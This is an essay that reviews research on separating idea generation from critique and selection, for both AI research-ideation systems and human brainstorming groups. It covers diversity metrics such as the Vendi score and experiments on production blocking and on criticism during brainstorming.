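# Separating idea generation from critique when AI systems propose research directions

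## Generating, criticising and selecting ideas: the basic arrangements

Research ideation is the stage of scientific work in which someone proposes what to study and how. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that read and write text, now do this as one step of automated research. In *AI for Auto-Research*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) survey the field up to June 2026 and describe one system, FARS, that produced 100 papers in a 228-hour run. They define idea generation as generating, refining and evaluating hypotheses, which combines three different activities. Writers on human brainstorming have argued since the mid-twentieth century that people should produce ideas first and judge them later. Whether this advice suits AI systems depends partly on what the designer separates.

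The generator is the model, agent or person that produces ideas. An agent here is a language model that plays an assigned role over several turns. Critique is a comment on an idea that goes back to the generator, which may then revise the idea. Selection means scoring or ranking finished ideas to decide which to pursue, without returning anything to the generator, and whoever does this is the judge. Evaluation covers both critique and selection. A remark such as "this test would flag honest mistakes as lies" is critique if the generator reads it, and part of selection if it only lowers the idea's score.

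### One request, four arrangements

Suppose a research group asks an AI system for ten ways to detect deception in a language model, meaning cases where the model's answer conflicts with information it demonstrably has. One idea is to train a probe, a small classifier, on the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while answering). Another is to ask the model the same question in two languages and look for contradictions. The group could organise the search for such ideas in at least four ways.

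A system can write far more than the ten ideas it needs, with no critique until the list is complete, and then have a judge pick ten. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) built such a system in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* For each topic, it retrieved related papers, wrote 4,000 short "seed" ideas, removed near-duplicates and expanded the rest into full proposals. A coarse filter for novelty and feasibility removed about 1% of the proposals. The rest entered a Swiss-system tournament, which pairs proposals with similar running scores. A language model picked the better proposal in each pair, and the winner gained a point. The proposals were ranked by their points after five rounds, and none of these results were fed back to the generator.

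Or the system could criticise and revise each idea as it appears. For example, the generator proposes the two-language test, a critic replies that translation errors would look like lies, and the generator adds a control set of questions that the model has no reason to lie about. Ueda, Hirota and colleagues (2025) studied several versions of this critique-revision loop in *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation*. In the simplest, one model comments on its own ideas and rewrites them once. Other versions repeat the cycle up to four times, collect comments from up to four parallel critics before a single rewrite, or give the critic a speciality such as physics. Late selection can also follow the loop. According to the summary in *MIRAI* (2026), The AI Scientist, an early system for writing whole papers, refines its ideas through self-reflection and only then filters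 them for the most novel.

In another arrangement, several agents write alone and then discuss. For example, five agents might each draft a few deception tests without seeing the others' drafts, then pool the tests and argue about them. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, included such a "blind-writing" phase among the structures they tested on research proposals. Do, Duong and colleagues (2024) used a related design in *Multi-expert Prompting Improves Reliability, Safety and Usefulness of Large Language Models*. They had one model answer a question separately as several simulated experts, merge the answers, and choose the best from among the merged and individual versions. The simulated experts never talk to one another, and the purpose was to get better answers, not a wide range of ideas.

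Finally, several agents could talk from the start. One suggests a probe, the next reads that suggestion and offers a better probe, and a third objects to both. In the general pipeline that Chen and colleagues describe, each agent reads the discussion so far before adding to it, and an editor agent writes up the result as a single proposal. The agents generate, criticise and select ideas in the same discussion. If no agent mentions the two-language test, the transcript doesn't show whether one would have done so without the talk about probes.

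### Three things that "separation" can mean

The arrangements differ in whether generators work independently, whether critique is withheld, and whether selection is postponed. A generator is independent if it does not see other generators' ideas while it works. Critique is withheld if the generator receives no comments while it is producing ideas. Selection is postponed if nobody ranks or discards ideas until the whole set exists.

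| Arrangement | Independent generators | No critique during generation | Selection only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate everything, then select | Only if each idea gets a fresh prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Criticise and revise each idea as it appears | Possible | No | Possible |
| Write alone, then discuss | Yes, until the discussion | Yes, until the discussion | Yes |
| Talk from the start | No | Only under a rule against it | Rarely |

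The system that Si and colleagues built shows why the qualifications in the table matter. It generated ideas without critique and left selection until late, but successive ideas were not independent of one another, because the prompt included the titles of all earlier ideas and an instruction to avoid repeating them. By the five-hundredth idea, the prompt contained hundreds of the model's own earlier titles.

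A pipeline can have independence, withheld critique or postponed selection without the other two. It has only independence if five agents work in isolation and each criticises, rewrites and discards its own deception tests as it goes. It has only withheld critique if the agents share a chat in which they may only add ideas, while a judge accepts or rejects each idea on arrival, without comment, and ends the session after accepting ten. It has only postponed selection if the agents argue over and rewrite everyone's tests as a group and rank them at the end.

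Deferred evaluation, the usual name for the brainstorming advice, combines withholding critique with postponing selection. It does not specify whether the generators can see each other's work, which makes experiments harder to interpret. Agents who write alone before discussing usually differ from agents who talk from the start in both how they exchange ideas and when they criticise them, so we can't tell which difference changed the results.

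### Osborn's rules and the nominal group technique

The advice to defer judgement goes back to Alex Osborn, a partner in an advertising firm who began developing techniques for creative problem solving in 1939. According to *Not Quite Equal Odds*, Osborn was frustrated with the quality of his employees' ideas and came to believe that group sessions produced better ones. His rules for a brainstorming session were to hold back criticism, welcome wild ideas, aim for quantity and build on what others had said. He wrote, "It is almost axiomatic that quantity breeds quality in ideation."

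Osborn reasoned that more ideas mean more chances of a good one. The psychologist Dean Simonton later proposed a similar "equal-odds rule", by which the number of successful ideas rises in proportion to the number produced. The argument holds only if the extra ideas differ from one another. A hundred rewordings of the activation probe give the group about as many chances of success as one probe does. According to *Enhancing Collaborative Ideation in Organizations*, the push for quantity is the best supported of Osborn's rules. Experiments that lift the ban on criticism have tested that rule separately.

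Participants in Osborn's sessions deferred evaluation, but they shared their ideas with the group instead of working independently, because people can only build on one another's ideas if they hear them.

The nominal group technique changed that. André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven, working with David Gustafson, introduced it in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and *Ideometrics* gives as one of its aims to keep outspoken people from dominating a meeting. *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques* sets out four steps:

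1. Silent generation. Participants spend up to twenty minutes thinking or writing alone in response to a question.
2. Round robin. Each person in turn states one idea, and a facilitator records it word for word, without discussion, until no new ideas come.
3. Clarification. The group goes through the recorded ideas to make sure that everyone understands them.
4. Voting. Participants rank or rate the ideas.

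Descriptions of the clarification step disagree about whether it includes critique. In *Ideometrics*, the group discusses each idea only to understand it, without evaluating it. An exercise sheet titled *NOMINAL GROUP TECHNIQUE (NGT)*, which draws on the inventors' 1975 book, has the group discuss ideas for "clarification and evaluation" before a private vote. Under the first description, the whole procedure contains hardly any critique, while under the second, critique comes after people have committed their ideas to the list. The ideas are also not fully independent, because participants may think of new ones while listening to others during the round robin.

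The technique is easy to confuse with the nominal group used in psychology experiments. In a nominal group, people work alone and never meet, and a researcher later pools their ideas to compare them with those of a group that talks.

### Novelty, feasibility and diversity

The results of each arrangement can be judged by at least three criteria, including novelty and feasibility. Novelty is how far an idea departs from existing work. On the review form that Si and colleagues gave to expert reviewers, an idea scored 1 out of 10 for novelty if many existing ideas were the same, and 8 if it had major differences from all existing ideas. Feasibility is how likely it is that someone can carry out the idea with the means available. The form defined this for a typical computer science PhD student with one to two months, plenty of paid access to commercial models and few GPUs, so an idea that is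 feasible for a large AI company could score badly.

Idea diversity is how much the ideas in a set differ from one another. Judging novelty requires comparing an idea with something outside the set, such as published papers. *LigBench* (2026), a benchmark for generated research ideas, bases 70% of its novelty score on an idea's similarity to related papers it retrieves and 30% on a language model's own estimate of novelty. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 runnable research systems and found that only 38% reported any method for checking novelty.

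Every proposal in a set can be highly novel while the set has almost no diversity. Suppose nobody has published the two-language deception test, and the system returns ten proposals that each compare English with a different language, such as French, Welsh or Japanese. A reviewer who checks each proposal against the literature finds no precedent and marks all ten as clearly novel. But the group asked for ten methods and received roughly one, and if translation errors invalidate the Welsh version, they will probably invalidate the others too.

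### Turning similarity into numbers

Reading every pair of ideas is hopeless for large sets (4,000 ideas make almost eight million pairs), so researchers automate the comparison. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. Both Si and colleagues and Ueda and colleagues used MiniLM, a small model whose vectors have 384 entries. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

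cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds the products, and the denominator divides out the lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1 and perpendicular vectors score 0. With two entries instead of 384, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96.

The simplest measure of diversity built on this is the non-duplicate ratio, the share of generated ideas left after near-copies are removed. Both groups treated two ideas as duplicates when their similarity exceeded 0.8, a threshold that Si and colleagues chose by inspecting pairs by hand. In their data, about 200 of every 4,000 ideas remained, a ratio of 5%. Ueda and colleagues got 69% from a single model without critique, in a set-up modelled on the earlier one. The two ratios are not comparable, because Ueda and colleagues generated only 100 ideas per topic in each configuration. The ratio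 tends to fall as a set grows, since each new idea has more earlier ones it could duplicate. The two studies also used different models.

A fixed threshold has another weakness. If every pair among ten ideas has a similarity of 0.79, the filter removes none of them and the ratio is 100%.

The Vendi score avoids the threshold. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted it from ecology, where researchers estimate the "effective number" of species in a population. For n ideas, one fills an n-by-n table K with the similarity of every pair, so that the diagonal holds 1s, and divides every entry by n. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrix, p₁ to pₙ, measure how its total spreads over independent directions. They are never negative and they sum to 1, so they behave like population shares. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

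Vendi score = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), counting 0 log 0 as 0

Four wholly unrelated deception tests score 4, because K has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so every eigenvalue of K/4 is 1/4 and the entropy is log 4. If the tests form two identical pairs, with the pairs unrelated to each other, the eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, and the score is 2. Four identical tests score 1. Partial resemblance gives intermediate scores, so two such pairs with a similarity of 0.8 inside each pair score about 2.8. The score also depends on how evenly the tests are divided. Three copies of one test plus one unrelated test score about 1.75, less than two identical pairs. The ten ideas that fell below the threshold at 0.79 score about 2.5.

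Averaging the distance between all pairs is easier than computing the Vendi score, but it can miss clusters of copies. When Friedman and Dieng compared programs that generate molecules, one ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but last by Vendi score, because its output mixed very different molecules with groups of identical or nearly identical ones. The practical difference seems smaller for research proposals. When Chen and colleagues had five experts compare sets of proposals for diversity, the Vendi score agreed with the experts in 87% of cases and average pairwise distance in 81%.

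### What the measures miss

None of these diversity scores measures quality, so each needs to be paired with a measure that does. Friedman and Dieng point out that random noise can get a high Vendi score, so ten paragraphs of unrelated nonsense would score higher than ten sensible deception tests.

The harder problem is that the results depend on which differences between proposals the embedding model captures. Proposals on one topic share a vocabulary and often the same headings. "Train a model to report its own lies" and "train a second model to report the first one's lies" use nearly the same words, so an embedding may put them close together, but they are different research projects that would fail for different reasons. An embedding may also put "a linear probe on the residual stream" and "a simple classifier fitted to internal activations" far apart, although they describe much the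 same experiment.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures on collections whose diversity they controlled. They varied the number of categories, the evenness of the spread across them, or the distance between them, and checked whether each measure ordered the collections correctly. On sentences from Wikipedia, the Vendi score's rank correlation with the true order averaged 0.77, where 1 is perfect. The best measure, graph entropy, reached 0.88, and they advise against using average pairwise distance. When they swapped in an embedding model that responds to writing style, the measures stopped tracking diversity of meaning. Their tests used single sentences, and they leave open whether the rankings hold for longer texts, such as research proposals.

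So I would not read a Vendi score as a literal count of ideas.

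## Why people working apart produce more ideas than groups

Osborn claimed that the average person can think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. A fair test has to compare each group with the same number of people working alone, because four people will nearly always produce more ideas than one. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, credit the first test to Taylor, Berry and Block, who in 1958 had forty-eight men brainstorm alone and another forty-eight brainstorm in twelve groups of four. The researchers then randomly sorted the men who had worked alone into twelve "nominal groups" of four, pooled each nominal group's ideas, and counted an idea once even if several men had thought of it.

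Pooling the ideas and removing duplicates makes the comparison fair. Suppose four researchers each think of ten deception tests alone, and 15 of the 40 repeat a test already counted. The nominal group scores 25. A real group of four would also score 25 if meeting neither helped nor hindered them, so the meeting has added something only if they score higher. Taylor, Berry and Block found the reverse of what Osborn had promised, with nominal groups producing nearly twice as many different ideas as groups that talked. Nominal groups did better in 18 of the 22 such experiments that Diehl and Stroebe listed. The other four showed no difference, and all of them used groups of two.

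One objection to the comparison is that four people in a 15-minute meeting have to share the talking time. Diehl and Stroebe considered giving groups of four an hour, but members could think while others talked, so they would have had four times as long to think as people working alone. The groups also didn't seem short of time. In one of Diehl and Stroebe's experiments, groups had produced more than 90% of their ideas after 10 to 12 of the 15 minutes, and in another, people talked for only 73% of the session.

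Diehl and Stroebe applied Osborn's rules, including the ban on criticism, to everyone, whether they worked alone or in groups. The gap in the number of ideas therefore measures how much working together reduces output when nobody criticises ideas or selects among them, not the effect of the ban itself.

### Four experiments on the cause

Psychologists had three main explanations for why groups produce fewer ideas than people working apart. Group members might leave the work to others because nobody will know who contributed what (free riding). They might keep their odder ideas to themselves because they fear being judged (evaluation apprehension). Or they might produce less because only one person can talk at a time and the others have to wait (production blocking).

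Diehl and Stroebe first tested whether free riding explains the loss. Forty-eight schoolboys brainstormed for 15 minutes about relations between Germans and foreign guest workers, either alone or in groups of four. Half expected the researchers to assess each person's ideas, and half expected them to assess the pooled ideas of four people. If free riding explains the loss, groups whose members expect individual assessment should do about as well as nominal groups, which pool the ideas of four people working alone. But under individual assessment, real groups produced 32 ideas and nominal groups produced 84. Under collective assessment, they produced 24 and 65. The type of assessment accounted for only 8% of the variance in the number of ideas, while working alone or together accounted for 83%.

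The next experiment tested the effect of fear of judgement on 36 psychology students who brainstormed alone. The experimenters told some of them that judges behind a one-way mirror were rating their ideas, told others that students in psychology classes would watch the video, and mentioned no audience to the rest. Students averaged about 47 ideas per topic without an audience and about 26 with either kind of audience. The drop was at least as large on harmless topics, such as television entertainment, as on politically awkward ones, such as how to reduce the number of guest workers. People evidently hold back when they expect to be judged, but this experiment doesn't show that members of a group hold back for the same reason.

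To test whether fear of judgement holds groups back, Diehl and Stroebe had 64 students generate ideas either in real groups or in nominal groups, whose members worked alone and had their ideas pooled. Some sessions had an audience of judges and a camera. If people in real groups already fear one another's judgement, an audience should reduce their output less than it reduces the output of people working alone. The audience cut the output of nominal groups from 92 ideas to 72, and that of real groups from about 44 to 38. The drop was larger for nominal groups, as predicted, but the difference between the two drops was far from statistically significant. With only two groups in each of eight conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. It is more telling that nominal groups with an audience still produced far more ideas than real groups without one.

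The last experiment varied whether people had to wait their turn to speak. Sixty students brainstormed about how to reduce unemployment in Germany. In three of the five conditions, four people sat in separate rooms, each with a microphone and a display of four lights. Each person's light came on when they spoke and went off after 1.5 seconds of silence. Some people could speak only when no one else's light was on, while others could ignore the lights.

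| Condition | Had to wait | Heard the others | Different ideas per four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group around a table | Yes | Yes | 56 |
| Separate rooms, obeying the lights, with earphones | Yes | Yes | 38 |
| Separate rooms, obeying the lights, no earphones | Yes | No | 46 |
| Separate rooms, ignoring the lights | No | No | 103 |
| Alone, no lights | No | No | 106 |

The contrast between waiting and not waiting accounted for 96% of the variance between the conditions. The people who waited without earphones could not hear the others and knew that the others could not hear them, so they had nobody to copy and no reason to fear the group's reaction. They still produced less than half as many ideas as the people who ignored the lights.

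However, no condition let people hear the others without having to wait, which is roughly the position of an AI agent that reads a shared transcript. Each condition also had only three groups, so the lack of a significant difference between 38 ideas with earphones and 46 without is weak evidence that hearing others does no harm.

*The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking* (1992), a master's thesis, describes a similar test with 171 students in groups of three. Outside evaluation had no significant adverse effect, but groups with less blocking produced significantly more ideas.

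### The dispute over fear of judgement

Mullen, Johnson and Salas did not accept that waiting was the main cause. In a 1991 meta-analysis of earlier experiments, they found that groups do worse than nominal groups in both the number and the quality of ideas. Byron quotes their verdict that the popularity of brainstorming is "unequivocally and substantively misguided". The loss was greater in larger groups, when an experimenter stayed in the room, when people spoke into a tape recorder instead of writing, and when members of the nominal group worked alone rather than in one another's company. Mullen and colleagues thought that social explanations, such as nervousness in front of others, fitted this pattern best.

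Diehl and Stroebe objected that real groups always have to take turns and nominal groups never do, so moderator variables can only show what makes the basic productivity loss larger or smaller, not what produces it. This seems right, and the experiment with the lights is better evidence of the cause because it switched waiting on and off. But the moderator variables are still a reason to think that an audience makes the loss somewhat larger.

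Recent experiments on anonymity test how fear of judgement affects people who already work apart. In *The impact of mixed-anonymity on brainstorming performance*, Wöllner, Schweisfurth and Brem (2026) had students write product ideas alone. Each student was told that names would be attached to all the ideas, to none of them, or only to the top three after an anonymous evaluation. The researchers called the last arrangement mixed anonymity and expected it to reduce both fear of judgement and free riding.

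Wöllner and colleagues compared students' ideas under promises of full anonymity, mixed anonymity and no anonymity. Among 216 students who each worked under one promise, they found no significant differences in the number of ideas, their novelty or their value to users. Another 192 students worked under all three promises in turn. GPT-4 rated their ideas as more novel under mixed anonymity, by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale compared with full anonymity and by 0.28 compared with no anonymity, but the ideas were no more numerous or useful. Reduced fear of judgement can't explain the gain over full anonymity, because the students reported more fear under mixed anonymity.

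In both experiments, students who reported more fear wrote fewer ideas, but their ideas were no less novel. The students reported their fear after they had finished, so having few ideas may also have made them uneasy. The promise about names had no significant effect on how many ideas they produced.

Social pressure may matter more when people talk. *When Feedback Backfires* reports an experiment in which some online teams saw a live display of how long each member had spoken. Those teams averaged 7 ideas, compared with 12 for teams without the display. The display made idle members visible, so it should have helped if free riding were the main problem. The paper suggests that it added pressure or distracted people.

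### What waiting does to thought

Diehl and Stroebe showed that waiting reduced the number of ideas, but they couldn't show how it did so. They suggested that people can hold only a few ideas in short-term memory, so someone busy remembering one idea isn't developing the next. They also suspected that motivation played a part, because someone alone with a microphone feels obliged to fill the 15 minutes, while a member of a group can relax and let others talk.

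In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx (2003) tested how waiting affects thinking by having individuals work at computer terminals that imposed a delay between having an idea and expressing it. Long delays disrupted the organisation of people's ideas, and unpredictable delays made their thinking less flexible. Not knowing when one's turn will come is therefore a separate problem from the length of the wait.

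*How the group affects the mind* (2006) proposes a model called search for ideas in associative memory to explain these effects. In this model, a person repeatedly searches memory in two stages, first activating some relevant knowledge and then using it to produce ideas. Someone thinking about deception tests might recall how police interview suspects and quickly think of three tests: asking for the story backwards, asking about irrelevant details, and asking again a week later. If they have to wait for a turn after thinking of the first test, they may never think of the other two. According to the model, taking turns interferes with both stages, but other people's ideas help with the first because they bring to mind knowledge that a person wouldn't have reached alone.

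If that is right, people should do best when they can see one another's ideas without having to wait. Writing is the simplest way to arrange this. Diehl and Stroebe cite a 1974 experiment in which groups of three produced more ideas when each member wrote down their own than when they dictated them to a recorder. In electronic brainstorming, everyone types at the same time and also sees the others' ideas on the screen, a combination missing from the experiment with the lights.

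*Electronic Brainstorming And Group Size* (Gallupe, Dennis and colleagues, 1992) compared typing with talking in groups of 2 to 12 students. The larger groups produced more unique ideas and more high-quality ideas when they typed, while the small groups showed fewer differences. We would expect this if waiting to speak reduces the number of ideas, since the wait gets longer as a group grows. But outperforming a group that talks is a weak test, and the comparison with nominal groups is harder to interpret.

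Dennis and Valacich (1999), in *Research Note. Electronic Brainstorming*, concluded that small groups would do no worse, and possibly better, as nominal groups, whose members work apart and pool their ideas, but that large groups clearly benefit from typing together. A reply, *Research Note. The Illusion of Electronic Brainstorming Productivity*, agreed about small groups but argued that there was insufficient evidence for the claim about large groups, which it took to mean those with nine or more members.

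The timing of ideas may explain some of the mixed results. In an experiment in *Patterns in Electronic Brainstorming*, nominal groups produced more ideas than electronic groups at the start of the session and fewer at the end. Other people's ideas may distract people while they still have plenty of their own, and become useful once they run out. The same experiment found no sign of free riding in larger groups. Reading others' ideas seems to do little harm once people no longer have to wait their turn, and it may help large groups late in a session.

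### Number, average and best

The results so far have mostly been about the number of ideas. Researchers also report the average quality of the ideas, the number of good ideas (those rated above some threshold), and occasionally the quality of the best idea. Some older studies added up the quality ratings of all the ideas, but this total mostly reflects how many ideas there were. Diehl and Stroebe found six studies that used such a total, and nominal groups did better in all of them. Results on the other quality measures were inconsistent.

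A method can improve one of these measures and leave another unchanged. In the free-riding experiment, the average originality and feasibility of ideas didn't differ significantly between real and nominal groups. Yet under individual assessment, the nominal groups had 13 good ideas each and the real groups had 3. The nominal groups had produced more ideas of every kind, including bad ones. Across the experiment, the correlation between the number of good ideas and the total number of ideas was 0.82. *Does quantity generate quality?* (2005) reports a correlation of 0.89 between quantity and quality in 69 groups, with quality defined as originality combined with usefulness.

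People can get better ideas by exploring one category in depth, as well as by producing more ideas. *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups* (2010), which reviews three decades of this research, reports that people had more original ideas when they did this.

A research group that can afford to pursue one project cares mostly about the best idea. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, say that most organisations would prefer 99 bad ideas and one outstanding one to 100 merely good ones. They treat each idea as a random draw from a distribution of quality. Let F(z) be the probability that a single idea has quality z or lower. If the group draws n independent ideas, the best of them is no better than z only if all of them are, so

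P(best ≤ z) = F(z)ⁿ

This probability falls as n grows, so the expected quality of the best idea rises. If quality follows a normal distribution, for example, the best of 12 ideas is on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 28 about 2.0 and the best of 100 about 2.5. Raising the mean raises the expected quality of the best idea by the same amount, and a wider spread usually raises it too, because the best ideas are then further above the mean. Rewordings of an earlier idea don't count towards n, because the formula holds only for independent draws.

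Girotra and colleagues compared two ways of organising a group by having 44 students from a product design course invent products for other students. In the team arrangement, four people worked together for 30 minutes. In the hybrid arrangement, people worked alone for 10 minutes, then spent 20 minutes in a group of four, sharing their ideas and adding new ones. Every student did both, with a different task each time. A panel of 41 business students rated the ideas' commercial value, and 88 potential customers rated how likely they were to buy each product.

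In a study by Girotra and colleagues, hybrid groups, whose members worked alone before working together, produced 28 ideas each, against 12 for teams that worked together throughout. Their average idea was also slightly better, by 0.27 points out of 10 for commercial value and 0.35 for intention to buy. The gap was larger for the five best ideas in each group, which averaged 6.0 for commercial value in hybrid groups and 5.2 in teams. Much of this gap comes from the longer list, since the top five of 28 ideas are a more selective set than the top five of 12. There was no significant difference in how much idea quality varied. When groups had to pick their own best five, the advantage in commercial value disappeared.

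Osborn wanted people to build on one another's ideas, and teams did this more. Coders classified each product by type, use and main benefit, and the researchers counted how many of these it shared with the idea just before it. Ideas that shared more were no better, and in one analysis they were worse. This is a crude measure of building on an idea, because it treats a second bicycle lock the same whether or not it improves on the first.

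There are two reasons for caution about this experiment. First, as usual when people write alone before they discuss, those working apart also worked without comments, so the result can't show which of the two made the difference. Second, an earlier version of the paper reported the opposite result for the best ideas. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where the Best and Worst Ideas Come From*, teams significantly outperformed the hybrid process at producing them when both had the same amount of time. The finding that working alone first yields more ideas fits decades of other research, but the finding about the best ideas has much less support.

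### When the evidence rules ideas out

Most brainstorming tasks have no wrong answers. For example, people can suggest any number of products to sell to students, and nobody tests the suggestions. A new research hypothesis, however, has to fit what people already know.

McGlynn, McGurk and colleagues (2004), in *Brainstorming and task performance in groups constrained by evidence*, studied brainstorming in a rule-induction task, in which people try to infer a rule from evidence that builds up over successive trials. Many rules fit the evidence early on, but only a few do later. Groups of four brainstormed possible rules early in the task, late in it or not at all, working either face to face or apart, as nominal groups. Nominal groups did better at brainstorming, but their advantage shrank when the brainstorming came late. Brainstorming generally didn't help people solve the task, though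 face-to-face groups that brainstormed early proposed more correct rules than those that brainstormed late.

This limits how far the earlier results apply to research. A group that is just starting on deception tests resembles the students inventing products, and probably gains from having its members write separate lists. A group that has already run twenty probes and knows why each failed has far fewer sensible next steps to list. Its members may gain more from going through the failures together, although McGlynn and colleagues found that the nominal advantage shrank, not that it reversed. And if extra hypotheses didn't generally help people find the right rule, a long list of proposals has little value in itself.

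### Which losses could software agents have?

Waiting for a turn seems to be the biggest reason human groups produce fewer ideas, and software agents can avoid it by writing in parallel. So the human experiments alone don't show that agents should work apart. If they should, it must be for another reason, and the obvious candidate is that agents in a group read one another's text.

Reading or hearing others' ideas hinders people too. Fradera (2011), in *Stuck on your ideas*, describes fixation as a narrowing of thought that occurs when people hear others' ideas. *Exposure to Ideas, Evaluation Apprehension, and Incubation Intervals in Collaborative Idea Generation* identifies the load on working memory as another problem and mentions that people produce more when they have fewer ideas to process at a time. *Enhancing Collaborative Ideation in Organizations* points out that people may also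 lower their effort to match the weakest members of the group.

People who never meet can also lose some of their independence by drawing on the same source. *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine* formed nominal groups from people who had listed uses for an umbrella, either with Google or without it. Small groups had more distinct ideas with Google, but groups of nine or more had more without it. Agents that run on the same language model have much more in common than people who use the same search engine, so their ideas may overlap more.

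The answers in the table are inferences from how such agents work.

| Cause of loss in human groups | Could software agents have it? |
|---|---|
| Production blocking: people lose ideas while they wait to speak | Not if they write in parallel. Agents that take turns don't forget while waiting, but each one reads more of the others' text before it writes. |
| Evaluation apprehension: people hold back ideas for fear of judgement | Not as fear. A prompt that mentions strict reviewers might still lead to safer proposals. |
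| Free riding: people leave the work to others | They have no effort to save, but an agent may agree with earlier text instead of adding to it. |
| Matching: people sink to the level of the weakest members | Possibly, if an agent imitates short or careless contributions in the transcript. |
| Overload: people can't listen and think at once | Less so, since the transcript stays available, though a long one may crowd out the original question. |
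| Fixation: early ideas pull later ones towards them | Yes, whenever agents read one another's ideas before writing their own. |
| Shared sources: people working apart consult the same material | Yes, and more strongly if all the agents run on one model. Working apart doesn't remove it. |

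## What happens when human groups may criticise while generating

Diehl and Stroebe applied Osborn's ban on criticism to everyone in their experiments, so their results can't show whether the ban helps. Osborn was sure that it did. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Improve Creative Brainstorming With Constructive Criticism* quotes his view that creativity is "so delicate a flower that praise tends to make it bloom", and that discouragement often kills it early. A fair test needs two sets of people whose brainstorming instructions differ only in whether they may criticise. The first experiments didn't meet this standard because they changed several instructions at once.

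### Early tests of Osborn's rules

*The Effects of Brainstorming Instructions and Cohesiveness on Group Problem Solving* (Ruh, 1967) describes the earliest tests, which involved students at the University of Buffalo. In 1959, Meadow, Parnes and Reese asked students who had nearly finished a course in creative problem solving to list uses for a coat hanger and a broom. Each student worked once with instructions to brainstorm and once with instructions not to. The students produced significantly more good ideas when they brainstormed, especially if they did so first. But they had just spent a semester learning the method, and may have tried harder when told to use it. Parnes and Meadow partly addressed this objection the same year by including untrained students, and found that both the instructions and the training increased the number of good ideas.

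All these students worked alone, so the ban on criticism could only stop them from discarding their own ideas before writing them down. The experiments therefore support postponing selection, but they provide little evidence on whether criticism from other people does harm.

It also wasn't clear that the ban had caused the improvement. In *Effects of variations in test direction on originality test response* (1964), Gerlach, Schutz and colleagues suspected that the wording of the test was responsible. They gave each of six versions of the coat-hanger task to about 20 people. According to Ruh, people simply told to give creative and original answers produced as many high-quality ones as people under brainstorming instructions. Johnson and colleagues found in 1967 that people asked for as many solutions as possible produced more good solutions, and more poor ones, than people asked for just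 one.

Osborn designed his rules for groups, but Ruh could find no direct test of whether they helped groups that talk, so Ruh ran one. 128 male students, in 32 groups of four, had ten minutes for each of five tasks, such as writing captions for a cartoon or predicting what would happen if the university abolished its rules on student behaviour. Ruh gave half the groups Osborn's rules and told the other half to present the best solutions they could.

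The groups with the rules produced significantly more solutions on all five tasks. For example, they wrote 37 sentences to the other groups' 24, and 39 captions to 29. They also produced more solutions rated superior (at least 5 out of 7) on every task, but this difference was significant only for inventing story titles (4.7 against 2.8). Ruh concluded that the results cast considerable doubt on the idea that brainstorming increases originality.

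This seems too harsh. With 16 groups in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed real differences, and all five differences pointed the same way. With the rules, 9% to 13% of solutions were superior, compared with 7% to 12% without them. The additional solutions were about as good as the rest, so groups with the rules produced a larger number of superior solutions mainly by producing more solutions overall.

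But Ruh also told the brainstorming groups, and not the others, to forget about quality because only quantity would count. *From Quantity to Quality* (Rietzschel, 2005) cites several experiments in which people produced more ideas when asked for as many as possible. The emphasis on quantity could account for much of what Ruh found, even if the ban on criticism had no effect.

### Telling groups to argue

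In *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity*, Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues had 52 groups of women at the University of California, Berkeley, spend 20 minutes coming up with ways to reduce traffic congestion in the San Francisco Bay Area. Another 39 groups of students in France did the same for Paris. Each group had five members, one of whom wrote down the ideas and took no part in the discussion.

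The experimenters asked every group for as many good solutions as possible and gave some groups no other instructions. They also told the rest that having many solutions is the best way to get good ones, and that they should say anything that came to mind. They then told some of these groups not to criticise anyone's ideas, and told others "you SHOULD debate and even criticize each other's ideas". Comparing these last two conditions tests the effect of the ban on criticism separately from the other advice.

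After the discussion, each person privately wrote down any ideas they had kept to themselves and any new ones. The researchers added these to a quarter of the group's ideas to get a total for each person.

| | No further advice | Told not to criticise | Told to criticise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group, United States | 19.8 | 23.7 | 24.8 |
| Ideas per group, France | 15.5 | 18.3 | 21.0 |
| Total per person, United States | 5.86 | 7.59 | 8.26 |
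| Total per person, France | 5.70 | 5.96 | 6.45 |

In both countries, groups told to criticise produced significantly more ideas than groups given no further advice. Groups told not to criticise fell in between and did not differ significantly from either.

The claim that encouraging criticism works better than banning it rests on the total number of ideas per person, which differed significantly once the researchers combined the two countries. They treated 246 people as separate cases in this test, although everyone in a group shared the same group score. Counting groups instead would leave about 60 cases. The researchers tested only one measure by group, the number of ideas in the discussion, and found no significant difference. They also counted the ideas without rating them, so the experiment can't show whether criticism made ideas more original or more useful.

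Still, if fear of criticism holds groups back, groups told to criticise one another should have produced fewer ideas, and there is no sign that they did.

Nemeth and colleagues offer three explanations. People may take criticism less personally when the instructions present it as a contribution to the group. Doing something normally considered rude may itself be liberating. They prefer the third explanation, that disagreement may lead people to look at a problem from more angles. They add that the disagreement has to be real, since in earlier experiments people who played devil's advocate stimulated less creative thought than people who actually disagreed.

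### Allies and opponents

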